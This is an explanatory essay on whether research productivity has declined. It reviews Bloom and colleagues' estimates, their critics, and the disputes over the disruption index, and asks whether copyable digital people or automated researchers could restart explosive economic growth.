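# Declining research productivity and whether digital people could restart rapid growth

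## The argument and the terms it uses

Research productivity, the amount of technological progress per researcher, has fallen for decades. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because companies kept hiring more of them. Some writers on the future of technology think the supply of researchers could one day grow far faster than it ever has, through "digital people", minds with human abilities that run on computers and that anyone with enough hardware could copy. These writers disagree about whether such a population could make the world economy grow many times faster than it does today, or whether the remaining discoveries are now too hard to find.

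The disagreement is clearest in a short exchange under *Forecasting transformative AI*, an August 2021 blog post by Holden Karnofsky, then co-CEO of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky argued that a growth explosion this century is plausible enough that economic history gives no good reason to dismiss forecasts of very powerful AI. The philosopher Magnus Vinding replied in the comments that the post left out the strongest reasons for doubt. He had listed these earlier that year in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, including slowing science, the approaching end of Moore's law (the regular doubling of chip density) and machines already close to their physical limits. He added in the comments that, since new insights per human have declined so quickly, even digital people "might not be enough" for a growth explosion, as "most of the insights may have been plugged already".

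Karnofsky answered that the growth models he draws on already include the decline, and that the papers presenting them discuss it at length. He had never assumed that each mind would keep finding as much as before. He said that using the decline to argue against explosive growth would require "a more specific, quantitative argument". Vinding did not offer one in his next comment. He turned to computer hardware, where progress was also slowing, and said he suspected that this was his main disagreement with Karnofsky.

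Vinding's remark is a single sentence. Spelled out, it needs three premises:

1. Research productivity has fallen sharply.
2. It fell because researchers have already found most of the insights within reach.
3. What remains is so costly to find that even the researchers whom digital people could supply would not make up for it.

From these it would follow that digital people would not bring explosive growth.

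Vinding stated versions of the first two and left the third implicit. Karnofsky's reply addresses the third. He can accept that research productivity has fallen, even for the reason Vinding gives, and still ask how the fall compares with the number of new researchers. If each discovery takes a thousand times as much research effort, a tenfold increase in researchers falls far short of making up for it, but a millionfold increase easily does.

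On a strong reading of the second premise, the stock of useful discoveries is nearly used up, and no number of researchers would help. On a weak reading, plenty remain but each takes more research effort. Vinding holds the weak one. In the discussion under his later essay *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, he wrote that humanity is obviously still far from the ultimate limits in many fields, and that he expects slower growth partly because future innovations look much harder to reap. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, because more researchers could in principle supply the extra effort.

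### What each side concedes

Both men hedge. Vinding uses "might" and "may", and in his 2021 list he claims only that a growth explosion is not the most likely outcome. In the later essay, he doesn't call any of his reasons strong on its own, but he thinks they are fairly compelling together.

Karnofsky concedes more than his conclusion might suggest. He told Vinding that, based on economic trends alone, he would put the chance of a growth explosion this century at "maybe 5-10%", with a question mark after the figure. He strongly agreed that the slowdown in world growth since the middle of the twentieth century counts as evidence. If insights per person had held steady and growth had not slowed, he would have written his whole series of posts very differently. He thinks the broad trends make the developments he describes only plausible. Only the analysis of AI in particular raises his estimate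 above even odds, "but not dramatically above".

Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* summarizes that analysis as of 2021. He put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He drew on a survey of AI researchers and an estimate of what it would cost to train a model as large as a human brain. These sources bear on when machines could do research, but not on how much growth a given amount of research produces. The third premise, if true, would therefore not change these dates, but it would rule out the explosion that is supposed to follow. Karnofsky acknowledged this gap in another comment, where he said he believes that fully automating science would speed it up dramatically, but that this is neither self-evident nor tightly proved by his series.

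### Digital people and automated researchers

The *Digital People FAQ* on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, introduces a digital person as a detailed computer simulation of a specific human being in a virtual environment, which reacts to virtual events just as the original person would. A digital person need not correspond to anyone living, and could hold a job over the internet or control a robot. Nobody can make one today. Karnofsky thinks the hard part is observing the brain well enough to know what to simulate, and he guesses that current computers might already be powerful enough to run the simulation.

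Two properties of digital people matter for economic growth: they can be copied, and they can run at different speeds. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky imagines a digital person who makes hundreds of copies of herself to try different approaches to a problem, keeps the most successful copy and then makes more copies of it. Digital people might run thousands or even millions of times faster than human beings, or slowly when computing power is expensive. Karnofsky repeats the claim that the economy could come to double every year or even every month from an earlier thought experiment about a machine that duplicates people.

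Automated researchers are a wider class of AI systems that do research, whether or not they resemble human minds. Karnofsky's term for the full version is PASTA, meaning AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He thinks that neuroscience alone is nowhere near copying a brain, and that if digital people arrive within decades, it will be because automated researchers came first and did the research needed to create them.

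The distinction affects the argument's second premise. A digital person has human abilities by definition, so it makes sense to count her as one more researcher, or as a thousand if she runs a thousand times faster, and to ask whether there are enough researchers. An automated researcher may be much better than people at some parts of research and useless at others. An insight is low-hanging, or "within reach", if finding it takes little effort given the tools and abilities of whoever is looking. A system with different abilities could therefore find some low-hanging insights where human beings and their digital copies had stopped finding any.

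### Measuring research productivity

Karnofsky asked for numbers, and numbers need a definition. Growth economists split the growth of a technology into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective researchers

If 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 2 percent a year, research productivity is 0.002 percent per researcher per year. If a generation later 4,000 researchers improve the same technology by 2 percent a year, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was, though people who use the technology would have noticed no change in the rate of improvement.

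The equation is true by definition, because research productivity means the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. The first premise alone is therefore not enough to determine what happens to growth, which also depends on how the number of researchers changes.

Economists calculate the number of "effective" researchers by dividing all research spending, including spending on equipment, by the wage of a skilled worker. A laboratory that spends $100 million a year when skilled workers earn $100,000 counts as 1,000 effective researchers, even if it employs only 600 people and spends the remaining $40 million on instruments and materials. If it doubled its staff at the same wage without buying more instruments or materials, it would count as 1,600. Digital people would add to the staff, but the supply of instruments might not grow as fast.

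Vinding's phrase, "new scientific insights per human", describes a different quantity from research productivity, which concerns percentage growth. Suppose each researcher adds the same amount to technology every year. By the time technology has doubled, that amount is half as large a percentage of it, so research productivity has halved. A fall in research productivity therefore does not by itself show that researchers are finding fewer things. They may be finding as many as ever, with each one adding a smaller percentage to a larger total.

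### A burst, a higher rate, or a rising rate

*Explosive growth* here means growth of the world economy above 30 percent a year, the threshold in Tom Davidson's report on AI and growth, which Karnofsky relies on. At 30 percent, the economy doubles in a little over two and a half years; at the recent rate of about 3 percent, it takes around 23. Some forecasters have much faster growth in mind. Vinding points out that an economy doubling every other month would grow by 6,300 percent a year, and that 30 percent is much closer to today's growth than to that. His doubts are strongest about growth above 1,000 percent. An argument against growth that fast may not rule out growth of 30 percent.

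How long the fast growth lasts matters as much as how fast it is. If copying raised the number of researchers in the earlier example from 1,000 to 20,000 overnight, the technology's growth would jump from 2 percent to 40 percent. For easy arithmetic, we assume that research productivity halves whenever technology doubles. We also leave out whatever digital people produce outside research.

If the number of researchers stays at 20,000, the faster growth is temporary. Growth falls below 30 percent after about ten months, reaches 20 percent after two and a half years, when technology has doubled once, and reaches 10 percent five years after that. Less than four decades after the jump, growth is 2.5 percent, close to its rate before the jump, though technology is sixteen times better.

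Sustaining growth of 40 percent a year requires the number of researchers to double each time technology does, so it must also grow by 40 percent a year for as long as the fast growth is to continue. *Accelerating growth* means that the growth rate itself keeps rising, which requires the number of researchers to grow at an ever-increasing rate.

The third premise therefore contains three claims, some harder to establish than others. To rule out even a burst, Vinding would need to show that the next few doublings of technology will soon take a prohibitive amount of research. To rule out lasting explosive growth, he only needs to show that the population of digital people cannot keep growing by tens of percent a year. Karnofsky's forecast needs only a burst, at least at the start. He told Vinding that he was arguing for enough acceleration to develop something as transformative as digital people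 quickly, which does not require the acceleration to last. But his picture of what digital people would do afterwards, with an economy that doubles every year or faster, does require explosive growth to continue for some time.

Vinding came closest to putting a number on his case in the discussion of his later essay. The number of robots in use was growing by roughly 12 percent a year. He argued that, with innovation per head in decline, the economy would grow no faster than 12 percent a year if robots one day made up the working population that matters and their number still grew at that rate.

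The ceiling does not quite follow. As long as technology improves, each robot produces a little more every year, so total output grows faster than the number of robots, provided materials and other inputs keep pace. If the number of robots doing research grew at the same rate as the rest, then under the halving rule above, technology growth would also settle at 12 percent, and output would grow by about 24 percent a year. That is double Vinding's figure but still below the threshold for explosive growth.

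The 12 percent figure is the weaker point. A commenter objected that the spread of today's robots is a poor guide to how fast machines would spread if they could replace human workers in every kind of work, just as the current rate of building fusion plants wouldn't predict the rate once fusion became the cheapest source of energy. The commenter also argued that growth could be explosive even as innovation per head fell, so long as extra output funds extra minds and those minds produce further innovations. Vinding replied that machines have been overtaking people at one task after another for decades while growth slowed, and that he saw no reason to expect future progress to be more sudden. By then the two were arguing mostly about how fast the population of artificial workers could grow, and much less about how many insights are left.

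## Research productivity in technology and the whole economy

The number of digital people needed to speed up growth depends on how fast research productivity falls. Bloom and colleagues measured the fall to test the assumption, made in many growth models, that research productivity is constant. In those models, a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing by the same percentage forever, and twenty times as many researchers permanently make it grow twenty times as fast. If the assumption were true, the first premise of Vinding's argument would be false.

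### From research spending to research productivity

For each case, Bloom and colleagues choose a measurable result, such as the number of transistors on a chip. They divide its growth rate by the number of effective researchers working to improve it and track how this ratio changes over the decades.

They count effective researchers by dividing research spending by the skilled wage, because research becomes more expensive as an economy grows, even if it gets no harder. Suppose 1,000 researchers raise productivity by 2 percent every year, and wages rise with productivity. After 35 years wages have doubled, so the same 1,000 people cost twice as much, even after adjusting for inflation. Dividing growth by inflation-adjusted spending would make research productivity appear to halve, although the same number of people produced the same growth. Dividing spending by the wage gives 1,000 effective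 researchers in both years.

They measure the wage as the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. In principle, this also adjusts for talent, because if a laboratory expands by hiring less able people at lower pay, its spending and measured research effort rise by less than its headcount. The results were similar when they used GDP per person instead.

They also assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas at any given moment. If researchers partly duplicate each other's work, that duplication accounts for some of the measured fall in productivity. Bloom and colleagues point out that research productivity would still decline even if the growth rate of research effort were halved, which they call an extreme adjustment.

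### Computer chips

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, which is growth of about 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. Bloom and colleagues treat this rate as constant up to 2014.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment from around the world by the graduate wage. Conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung also do other research, so the paper estimates their semiconductor spending from the share of their patents that concern semiconductors. By this measure, research effort was 18 times as high in 2014 as in 1971.

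From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35 percent a year while the number of effective researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its initial level. That is an average fall of 6.8 percent a year, or a halving about every ten years. If research productivity had stayed constant, growth would also have risen 18-fold, and the number of transistors on a chip would have been doubling about every six weeks by 2014.

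The estimated fall in research productivity depends on which spending counts. It is a factor of 8 if each company's spending counts only in proportion to its semiconductor patents, 26 with a broader count, and 347 with Intel's spending alone. Intel was a small newcomer in 1971, with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending, so the last figure mostly reflects the growth of one company. Missing some of the early companies would exaggerate the fall, and Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this by including firms that have since declined, such as Fairchild. Ideas borrowed from other fields, such as materials science, would make the fall look smaller, because they improve chips without adding to the measured research effort.

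### Crops, medicine, companies and the US economy

Bloom and colleagues applied the same method to yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, to deaths from cancer and heart disease, and to individual companies in Compustat, a database of publicly traded firms. The 2017 working-paper version gives these average rates of decline:

| | Fall in research productivity per year | Approximate time to halve |
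|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Crop yields | about 5% | 14 years |
| Cancer and heart disease | about 5% | 14 years |
| Publicly traded companies | about 10% | 7 years |
| Whole US economy | 5.1% | 13 to 14 years |

Research productivity fell at more than 85 percent of the companies, but the size of the decline varied widely around the average. In medicine, it fell by a factor of 1.2 for one disease and 25.3 for another, according to the published version.

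For the whole economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress by the growth of *total factor productivity*, the part of output growth that more labor and capital do not account for. It measures research effort by investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold while productivity growth has fallen by a factor of slightly less than two, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. According to the published version, the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

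Research productivity fell by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s. Most of that decline happened by the 1980s, and productivity fell by a factor of only 1.7 between then and the 2000s.

Studies of single technologies and of the whole economy address different objections to the claim that research productivity is falling. The number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold. This counts against the argument, made by some economists, that research productivity is constant because a larger economy makes more kinds of products, so the number of researchers per product need not rise. Research productivity also fell in the whole economy, where the figures include growth from new technologies. This matters because every technology could eventually run into diminishing returns while new ones kept appearing, as semiconductors did after the combustion engine.

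### Percentages or absolute steps

In the 2021 online essay *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues first object to how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. Under that definition, a constant flow of ideas raises technology by a constant percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors to a chip, the same data would show research productivity rising about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014.

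If an acre yields 100 bushels of corn and the yield rises by 1.5 bushels every year, the growth rate is 1.5 percent at first but only 1 percent once the yield reaches 150 bushels. If the number of researchers stays the same, research productivity measured by the growth rate has fallen by a third, although each researcher still adds as many bushels as before. Guzey and colleagues show that the actual yields of all four crops rose roughly in a straight line.

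Bloom and colleagues reply, in an appendix to the essay, that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentage growth because it underlies the rise in living standards, and they had already written that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They add that straight-line progress strengthens their case, because if it takes ever more researchers to keep adding the same number of bushels, it must take even more to keep adding the same percentage.

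The reply is right about growth, and the critics more or less agree. They write that the definition of an idea makes no difference to whether a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant growth rate. The debate over a growth explosion is about percentage growth rates, so Bloom and colleagues chose the right measure for it. But that measure can't show whether researchers are running out of things to find, so Vinding's second premise needs other evidence.

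Counting progress in absolute steps instead of percentages shrinks the measured fall in research productivity by the same factor by which the technology has improved. Chips have improved so much that the fall becomes an enormous rise, but US productivity has improved far less. Guzey and colleagues find that it, too, has risen roughly in a straight line since 1950, by about the same absolute amount each year. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, count about six times as many American researchers in 2017 as in 1960. On those figures, each researcher in 2017 added about a sixth as much as in 1960, even in absolute terms.

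The critics also accuse Bloom and colleagues of measuring idea output inconsistently across cases. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues count years of life saved rather than percentage gains, because life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues argue that if economists choose the unit to fit the past trend, idea output is roughly constant by construction, and measured productivity depends only on the number of researchers. This is a fair objection to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look", but the choice of unit makes little difference to the medical figures because life expectancy changes slowly. Between 1973 and 1982 it rose by 2.6 years from about 72, so an extra year was nearly the same percentage gain at the end of that period as at the start.

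A bigger change of unit does reverse the medical result. People's risk of dying rises steeply with age, so the critics think each extra year of life may take many more ideas than the last. On one scale that allows for this, they calculate that medical research productivity rose by a factor of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006.

### How firm is the figure for chips?

Guzey and colleagues also try to overturn the chip result with four adjustments:

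- They start from the eightfold rise in researchers that Bloom and colleagues found with their narrowest count.
- They halve it on the assumption that semiconductor research now serves twice as many uses, such as solar cells and sensors.
- They divide by four because the most talented engineers may have moved into software, leaving chip companies with less able researchers.
- They halve it again because older, more bureaucratic companies may get less out of their researchers.

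The eightfold rise becomes a fall by half, and research on chips seems to have become easier.

The critics call this a hypothetical exercise and say the number of researchers needed is extremely unlikely to have stayed constant. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues also ask whether anyone really believes that as many researchers of equal quality worked on chips in 1975 as in 2005.

The four adjustments are not equally good. The first comes from the original paper. The second is plausible, but the critics picked the number. For the third, they extrapolate from long-term studies of mathematically gifted young people, not from data on chip engineers. The fourth is a reason why research productivity might have fallen, so it can't be evidence that productivity did not fall. But it matters for the second premise of Vinding's argument, because a company that wastes its researchers' time will get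 less from them even if plenty of easy insights remain.

With only the first two adjustments, chip development still needed about four times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. The 18-fold figure is probably better read as one estimate from a wide range than as a measurement.

### What productivity statistics leave out

The evidence for the whole economy has a different weakness. Growth in total factor productivity is whatever remains of output growth after economists subtract the contributions of labor and capital. It reflects new technology, but also recessions, regulation, management and how well an economy uses its workers and machines.

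Guzey and colleagues point out that US productivity fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose by 16 percent. They note that Italy's productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, though its output per person had doubled. Free products also make output harder to measure. When Wikipedia displaced printed encyclopedias, readers got far more information, but the Encyclopaedia Britannica's lost sales reduced measured output.

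Bloom and colleagues conceded in the paper that productivity growth also reflects how well the economy allocates its resources, but argued that reasonable corrections for this would not change the basic result. Their reply to the critics doesn't discuss the issue.

Mismeasured growth probably can't explain the long-run decline in research productivity. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, so if research productivity had stayed constant, growth would now be 23 times as fast as it was then. If the economy's productivity grew by 1 percent a year in the 1930s, it would now be growing by 23 percent a year, and the statistics would have to be missing nearly all of that growth, which is more than free online services could account for.

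The objection is much stronger for recent decades. Research productivity fell by a factor of 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s, but the statistics would only need to miss about 40 percent of true growth in the 2000s to account for the whole fall. That seems high to attribute to the internet alone, but it isn't absurd.

### Are ideas harder to find, or harder to turn into growth?

Research spending leads to productivity growth in two steps. Researchers find ideas, and companies turn those ideas into output. Bloom and colleagues measure the two steps together. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separates them by linking US patents, used as a measure of ideas, to census records of American companies from 1977 to 2021.

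Their data show a pattern similar to that of Bloom and colleagues, with research spending roughly tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But patents, citations from other companies' patents, and "breakthrough" patents all rose per inflation-adjusted dollar of research between 1977 and 2017. The publicly traded companies in Compustat produced fewer patents per dollar, which may be why earlier studies found a decline, but their citations and breakthrough patents per dollar also rose.

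Fort and colleagues then examine how a company's patenting changes when it spends more on research. In the late 1970s, 10 percent more spending was associated with about 2.6 percent more patents. By the 2010s, it was associated with about 4.8 percent more. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each extra dollar buys less invention, although the estimates don't prove that the spending caused the patents. The link between a company's patents and its growth did not weaken either, but the growth left over after accounting for patents declined, especially after 2002.

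*The Rising Returns to R&D*, another Census Bureau working paper, offers similar evidence. It reports that the returns to research in US manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, and concludes that research results must also have gone out of date faster as companies competed more intensely over technology.

Fort and colleagues don't estimate how much of the measured fall their account would explain. It can't explain most of the 41-fold fall, because most of that happened before their data begin. Within their period, research spending rose roughly threefold while growth stayed flat, which leaves a gap of that size to explain.

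Their results only partly explain even that gap. They estimate that patents contributed a fairly steady amount to company growth throughout the period. Since research spending tripled, the growth that patents contributed per dollar of research must have fallen. The drag from other factors may explain why total growth slowed after 2002, but not why tripling research spending didn't increase the contribution from patents. Patents per dollar can rise while percentage growth per dollar falls, because a company with more patents needs more new ones each year to grow its stock by the same percentage.

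Another reason for doubt is that patents cover only some ideas. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that the ideas that matter most for growth might be unpatented ones that are getting harder to find. They also suggest that companies may now benefit less from each other's ideas. If so, some of what they classify as other factors is a decline in how much research contributes to the economy.

Still, their evidence weighs against the idea that researchers are coming up with less and less. Digital people working as additional researchers would probably keep producing plenty of inventions, but they would not remove whatever else is holding growth back.

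### Less able researchers

The remaining explanation is that the average researcher may have become less able. According to Ekerdt and Wu, the share of American workers employed in research rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent between 1960 and 2017. If the people best at research were already researchers in 1960, the profession could grow only by hiring people who were less good at it. Average output per researcher would then fall even if discoveries had not become harder to make.

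Ekerdt and Wu show that dividing research spending by the average wage does not correct for a decline in researchers' average ability, although it was meant to. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on 1,000 researchers at $100,000 each. Later the average researcher is half as able and earns $50,000, so the same budget pays for 2,000 people. Dividing the budget by the new average wage gives 2,000 effective researchers, although their combined ability is the same as before. The correct divisor is the price of a fixed amount of ability, and calculating it from average pay requires knowing how able the average researcher is.

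Ekerdt and Wu therefore estimate ability from earnings. They use census data from 1960 to 2017 and a survey that follows some college graduates between jobs. People who left research had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that those on the edge of the profession were less able than the average researcher. Earnings among graduates also became more unequal as more people went to college, as one would expect if colleges were admitting students with a wider range of ability.

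From these patterns, they estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49 percent, almost entirely because college education expanded. Researchers became a smaller share of graduates over the period, which on its own would have raised their average ability slightly.

According to the current abstract of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, research productivity has fallen half as much as earlier work found, once researchers' ability is taken into account. A sixfold rise in the number of researchers amounts to a threefold rise in total research ability, so for the same growth, research productivity falls threefold rather than sixfold.

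The estimate depends on a model of who chooses to become a researcher, and on the assumption that pay reflects ability. Guzey and colleagues doubt that assumption. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, who was about to co-found Apple, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, only 22 percent more than the average male graduate. If companies underpay their best researchers this much, earnings may be a poor measure of how far ability has fallen.

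Some evidence doesn't rely on pay. In a July 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu compare the test scores of two generations of Americans, from surveys that began in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later generation scored lower and varied more, while other workers showed no such change. They also compare inventors whose patents came out in the same year. Those who started in the 2010s received over 40 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after an adjustment for the general trend. Ekerdt and Wu warn that inexperience could explain part of this, especially if inventors now need longer to master their fields.

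The effect of digital people on growth depends heavily on how much of the decline in research productivity comes from harder discoveries and how much from less able researchers. Average ability falls only while the profession takes in a growing share of the population, so Ekerdt and Wu call this part of the decline transitional. Excluding it nearly doubles the long-run growth rate that standard models predict. Anyone who copied minds for research would presumably copy the best researchers, so a digital research population could grow without becoming less able.

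### How much of the fall remains

The older growth models were wrong to assume constant research productivity. Guzey and colleagues point out that even Paul Romer, whose 1990 model made the assumption famous, said in 2018 that the theory needs some form of diminishing returns or another constraint. None of the objections makes it plausible that the number of researchers working in 1960 could produce today's growth.

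The size of the fall is much less certain. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the US economy fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, halving about every 13 years. If lower average ability among researchers accounts for a factor of two, a fourfold fall remains, or a halving about every 20 years. Accounting for unmeasured growth would reduce the fall further, though nobody has shown by how much. Accounting for duplicated effort would also reduce it, but unlike the other two factors, duplication can't be set aside when considering digital people, because a large population of them might duplicate even more work.

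Vinding's first premise therefore holds if it means that maintaining the same percentage growth takes more and more researchers. The same data give much weaker support to his own wording, "new scientific insights per human", because transistors per researcher rose enormously and patents per research dollar went up. Finding out whether scientists discover less than they used to requires evidence about the discoveries themselves, such as papers and prizes.

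## Insights per scientist

Bloom and colleagues could measure technology by its percentage growth, but a theorem or a new particle doesn't make anything a fixed percentage better. To find out whether the average scientist now makes fewer discoveries, researchers have to count something else, such as papers, prizes or entries in histories of science.

Whether insights per scientist are rising or falling can depend on what researchers count as an insight. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, cite one estimate that the volume of scientific work grows by 8 to 9 percent a year and another that the number of scientists grows by just over 4 percent. They treat papers as a measure of the effort that goes into science, so rapid growth in papers makes slow progress look worse. They reject counting every paper as an insight, which would imply that insights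 per scientist are rising quickly.

### Lists of great discoveries

A stricter count includes only discoveries that historians thought worth recording. Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans compiled 8,583 important advances in science and technology. Jonathan Huebner took the 7,198 that occurred between the Dark Ages and 2005, divided them by population, and concluded that innovation per person was declining. Bruce Gary did a similar analysis of 1,510 great scientists whom Isaac Asimov chose for an encyclopedia. The totals rose ever faster in the industrial era, but the rate per person fell in recent times.

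Cowen and Southwood find this split in most of the evidence they review, with per-person measures tending to fall while totals hold up well. They are unsure whether to divide by population, because one discovery can benefit everyone, including the extra people in a larger population. That is a good reason to care about totals, but it gives Vinding's critics little support, because his claim is about what each additional mind contributes. The number of scientists has also grown faster than the population, so dividing by scientists would make the decline steeper.

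The lists are less reliable, because an encyclopedia has limited room and its editors can't yet know which recent discoveries will matter. Both problems make recent decades look less inventive than they were.

Cowen and Southwood conclude that scientific progress has slowed, but the eight kinds of evidence they cite are about technology, health and economic output, including productivity, crop yields and Moore's law. American life expectancy, for example, rose by 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century and has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. The earlier gains owed a lot to clean water and better hygiene reaching most of the population, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how often scientists discover things.

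They also think that Bloom and colleagues exaggerate the fall in research productivity. Many people counted as researchers spend much of their time on teaching or administration. The most productive research may also be in fields too new to compare with the past. For example, nobody in the 1960s was studying how to run a social network. But the figures for the whole economy do include growth from new fields.

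### Comparing Nobel Prizes

For their Atlantic essay *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen showed physicists, chemists and life scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own fields and asked which was more important. In an example from Clancy's *Science is getting harder*, a physicist might be asked to choose between giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007, and the Compton effect, which won in 1927. Collison and Nielsen used these choices to estimate how likely scientists were to prefer a discovery from each decade.

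Collison and Nielsen wrote that in physics, the 1970s and 1980s "don't look so good". They left out later decades because too few discoveries made since 1990 had won Nobel Prizes. Overall, they concluded that science "has slowed enormously per dollar or hour spent".

The survey gives only indirect evidence about the number of discoveries, because the number of prizes stays the same however many scientists there are. If ten times as many scientists made ten times as many great discoveries, the Nobel committees would have far more to choose from, and the average winning discovery should become more important. If later winning discoveries are no more important than earlier ones, the number of great discoveries probably hasn't kept up with the number of scientists.

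This inference assumes that scientists can compare discoveries from different eras fairly. Older discoveries have had more time to prove useful, and later discoveries build on them. A physicist judging the discovery of the neutron knows what it led to, but nobody can yet know everything a discovery from the 1980s will lead to.

The committees' growing preference for old work is harder to interpret. According to Clancy, about 90 percent of awards before the 1970s went to papers from the previous twenty years, but by 2015 the share was closer to 50 percent. Collison and Nielsen took the lack of prizes for recent work as a bad sign. UnHerd, a British online magazine, pointed out that committees may be waiting longer to see which discoveries last. The delay could even be a sign of success, because winners wait longer if scientists make more prizeworthy discoveries than there are prizes.

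Even a real slowdown in physics might matter little for growth. The science writer Philip Ball notes in The New World that the confirmation of the Big Bang and the discoveries of dark energy and the Higgs boson transformed science without any obvious effect on the economy.

### How the disruption index works

Prizes cover a tiny fraction of science, but a 2023 *Nature* study by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk covered 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used the "disruption index", which measures whether later authors who cite a paper also cite the work it was based on.

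Suppose a paper, X, cites two earlier papers, P and Q. Over the next five years, ten new papers cite at least one of the three:

- Six cite X alone.
- Two cite both X and P.
- Two cite Q but not X.

The index subtracts the papers that cite X together with its sources from those that cite X alone, and divides by the total:

disruption index = (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4

If all ten had cited X alone, the index would be 1, its maximum, which would suggest that X had made P and Q obsolete. If all ten had cited X together with P or Q, the index would be −1, which would suggest that X had consolidated earlier work.

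According to *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026), Park, Leahey and Funk found that the average disruption index fell by around 90 percent between 1945 and 2010, to close to zero. The finding came up in congressional hearings and White House speeches.

The index measures insight only if authors who cite paper X leave out the older references because X has replaced them, but they may leave them out for other reasons. Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors argued in *Research Policy* in 2026 that high scores in the social sciences usually reflect relabeled ideas, missing citations and subfields that ignore one another. The blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) explains their argument.

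### Missing references

The main dispute is about missing data. If the database has lost X's reference list, the two papers that cite both X and P are counted as citing X alone, and the two that cite only Q drop out of the calculation. X then scores 8/8, or 1, although the paper itself hasn't changed.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue that this happened on a large scale. The original study's histograms omitted 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with the maximum score because of a bug in the plotting software, but its averages still included them. Without them, the decline almost disappears for papers and shrinks substantially for patents.

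For papers, Holst and colleagues worked partly with SciSciNet, an open alternative to the database that the original study used. In SciSciNet, 97 percent of the papers with the maximum score had no recorded references. They looked up the originals of 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. The share of records without references shrinks over time in the databases, so the average index falls as the records improve.

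Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the critics' data are worse than their own. Of the 100 papers the critics looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, the commercial database behind the original study, and 45 of those had their references recorded correctly there. The critics' database, SciSciNet, also contains many documents that aren't research, including editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides.

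They then repeated the analysis without papers that lacked references, and the average paper still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics' own statistical model to the original data, the index fell by 0.082. They compared this drop to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

That comparison makes the remaining decline sound large, but it also shows how badly missing references can distort the average. When an ordinary paper's reference list is missing, its score rises by 0.96 points, about ten times the gap between an ordinary paper and a Nobel-winning one. A small share of bad records could therefore hide a big change in science or create the false appearance of one.

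Both sides seem to be partly right about papers. In an early draft of the original study, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), the index falls by about 0.15 between 1945 and 1959 alone. After adjusting for papers without references, it falls by 0.082 from 1945 to 2010. If the two figures are comparable, papers without references account for roughly half of the measured decline, perhaps more.

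*Nature* published the critique in August 2026 under a milder title, "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption". Vincent Ginis, who led the work, still says in a statement from Vrije Universiteit Brussel that correcting the errors removes almost the entire decline. He adds that this does not show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

For patents, the critics have the better case. The original study left out citations to patents published before 1976, so a 1980 patent that built on work from the 1960s seemed to have few sources or none. Macher, Rutzer and Weder restored these citations in work including *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023). According to the University of Basel's *Research has lost none of its innovative drive*, including them lowers the average index for 1980 from 0.39 to 0.09, and the index then fell only to 0.04 by 2005. The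 number of highly disruptive patents rose over the long term.

Park and colleagues report a much larger fall for patents, of 0.155 between 1980 and 2010, even with the critics' model. But that model only adjusts for patents with no recorded references. A patent missing half its references still looks more disruptive than it is, and restoring the missing citations corrects for that too.

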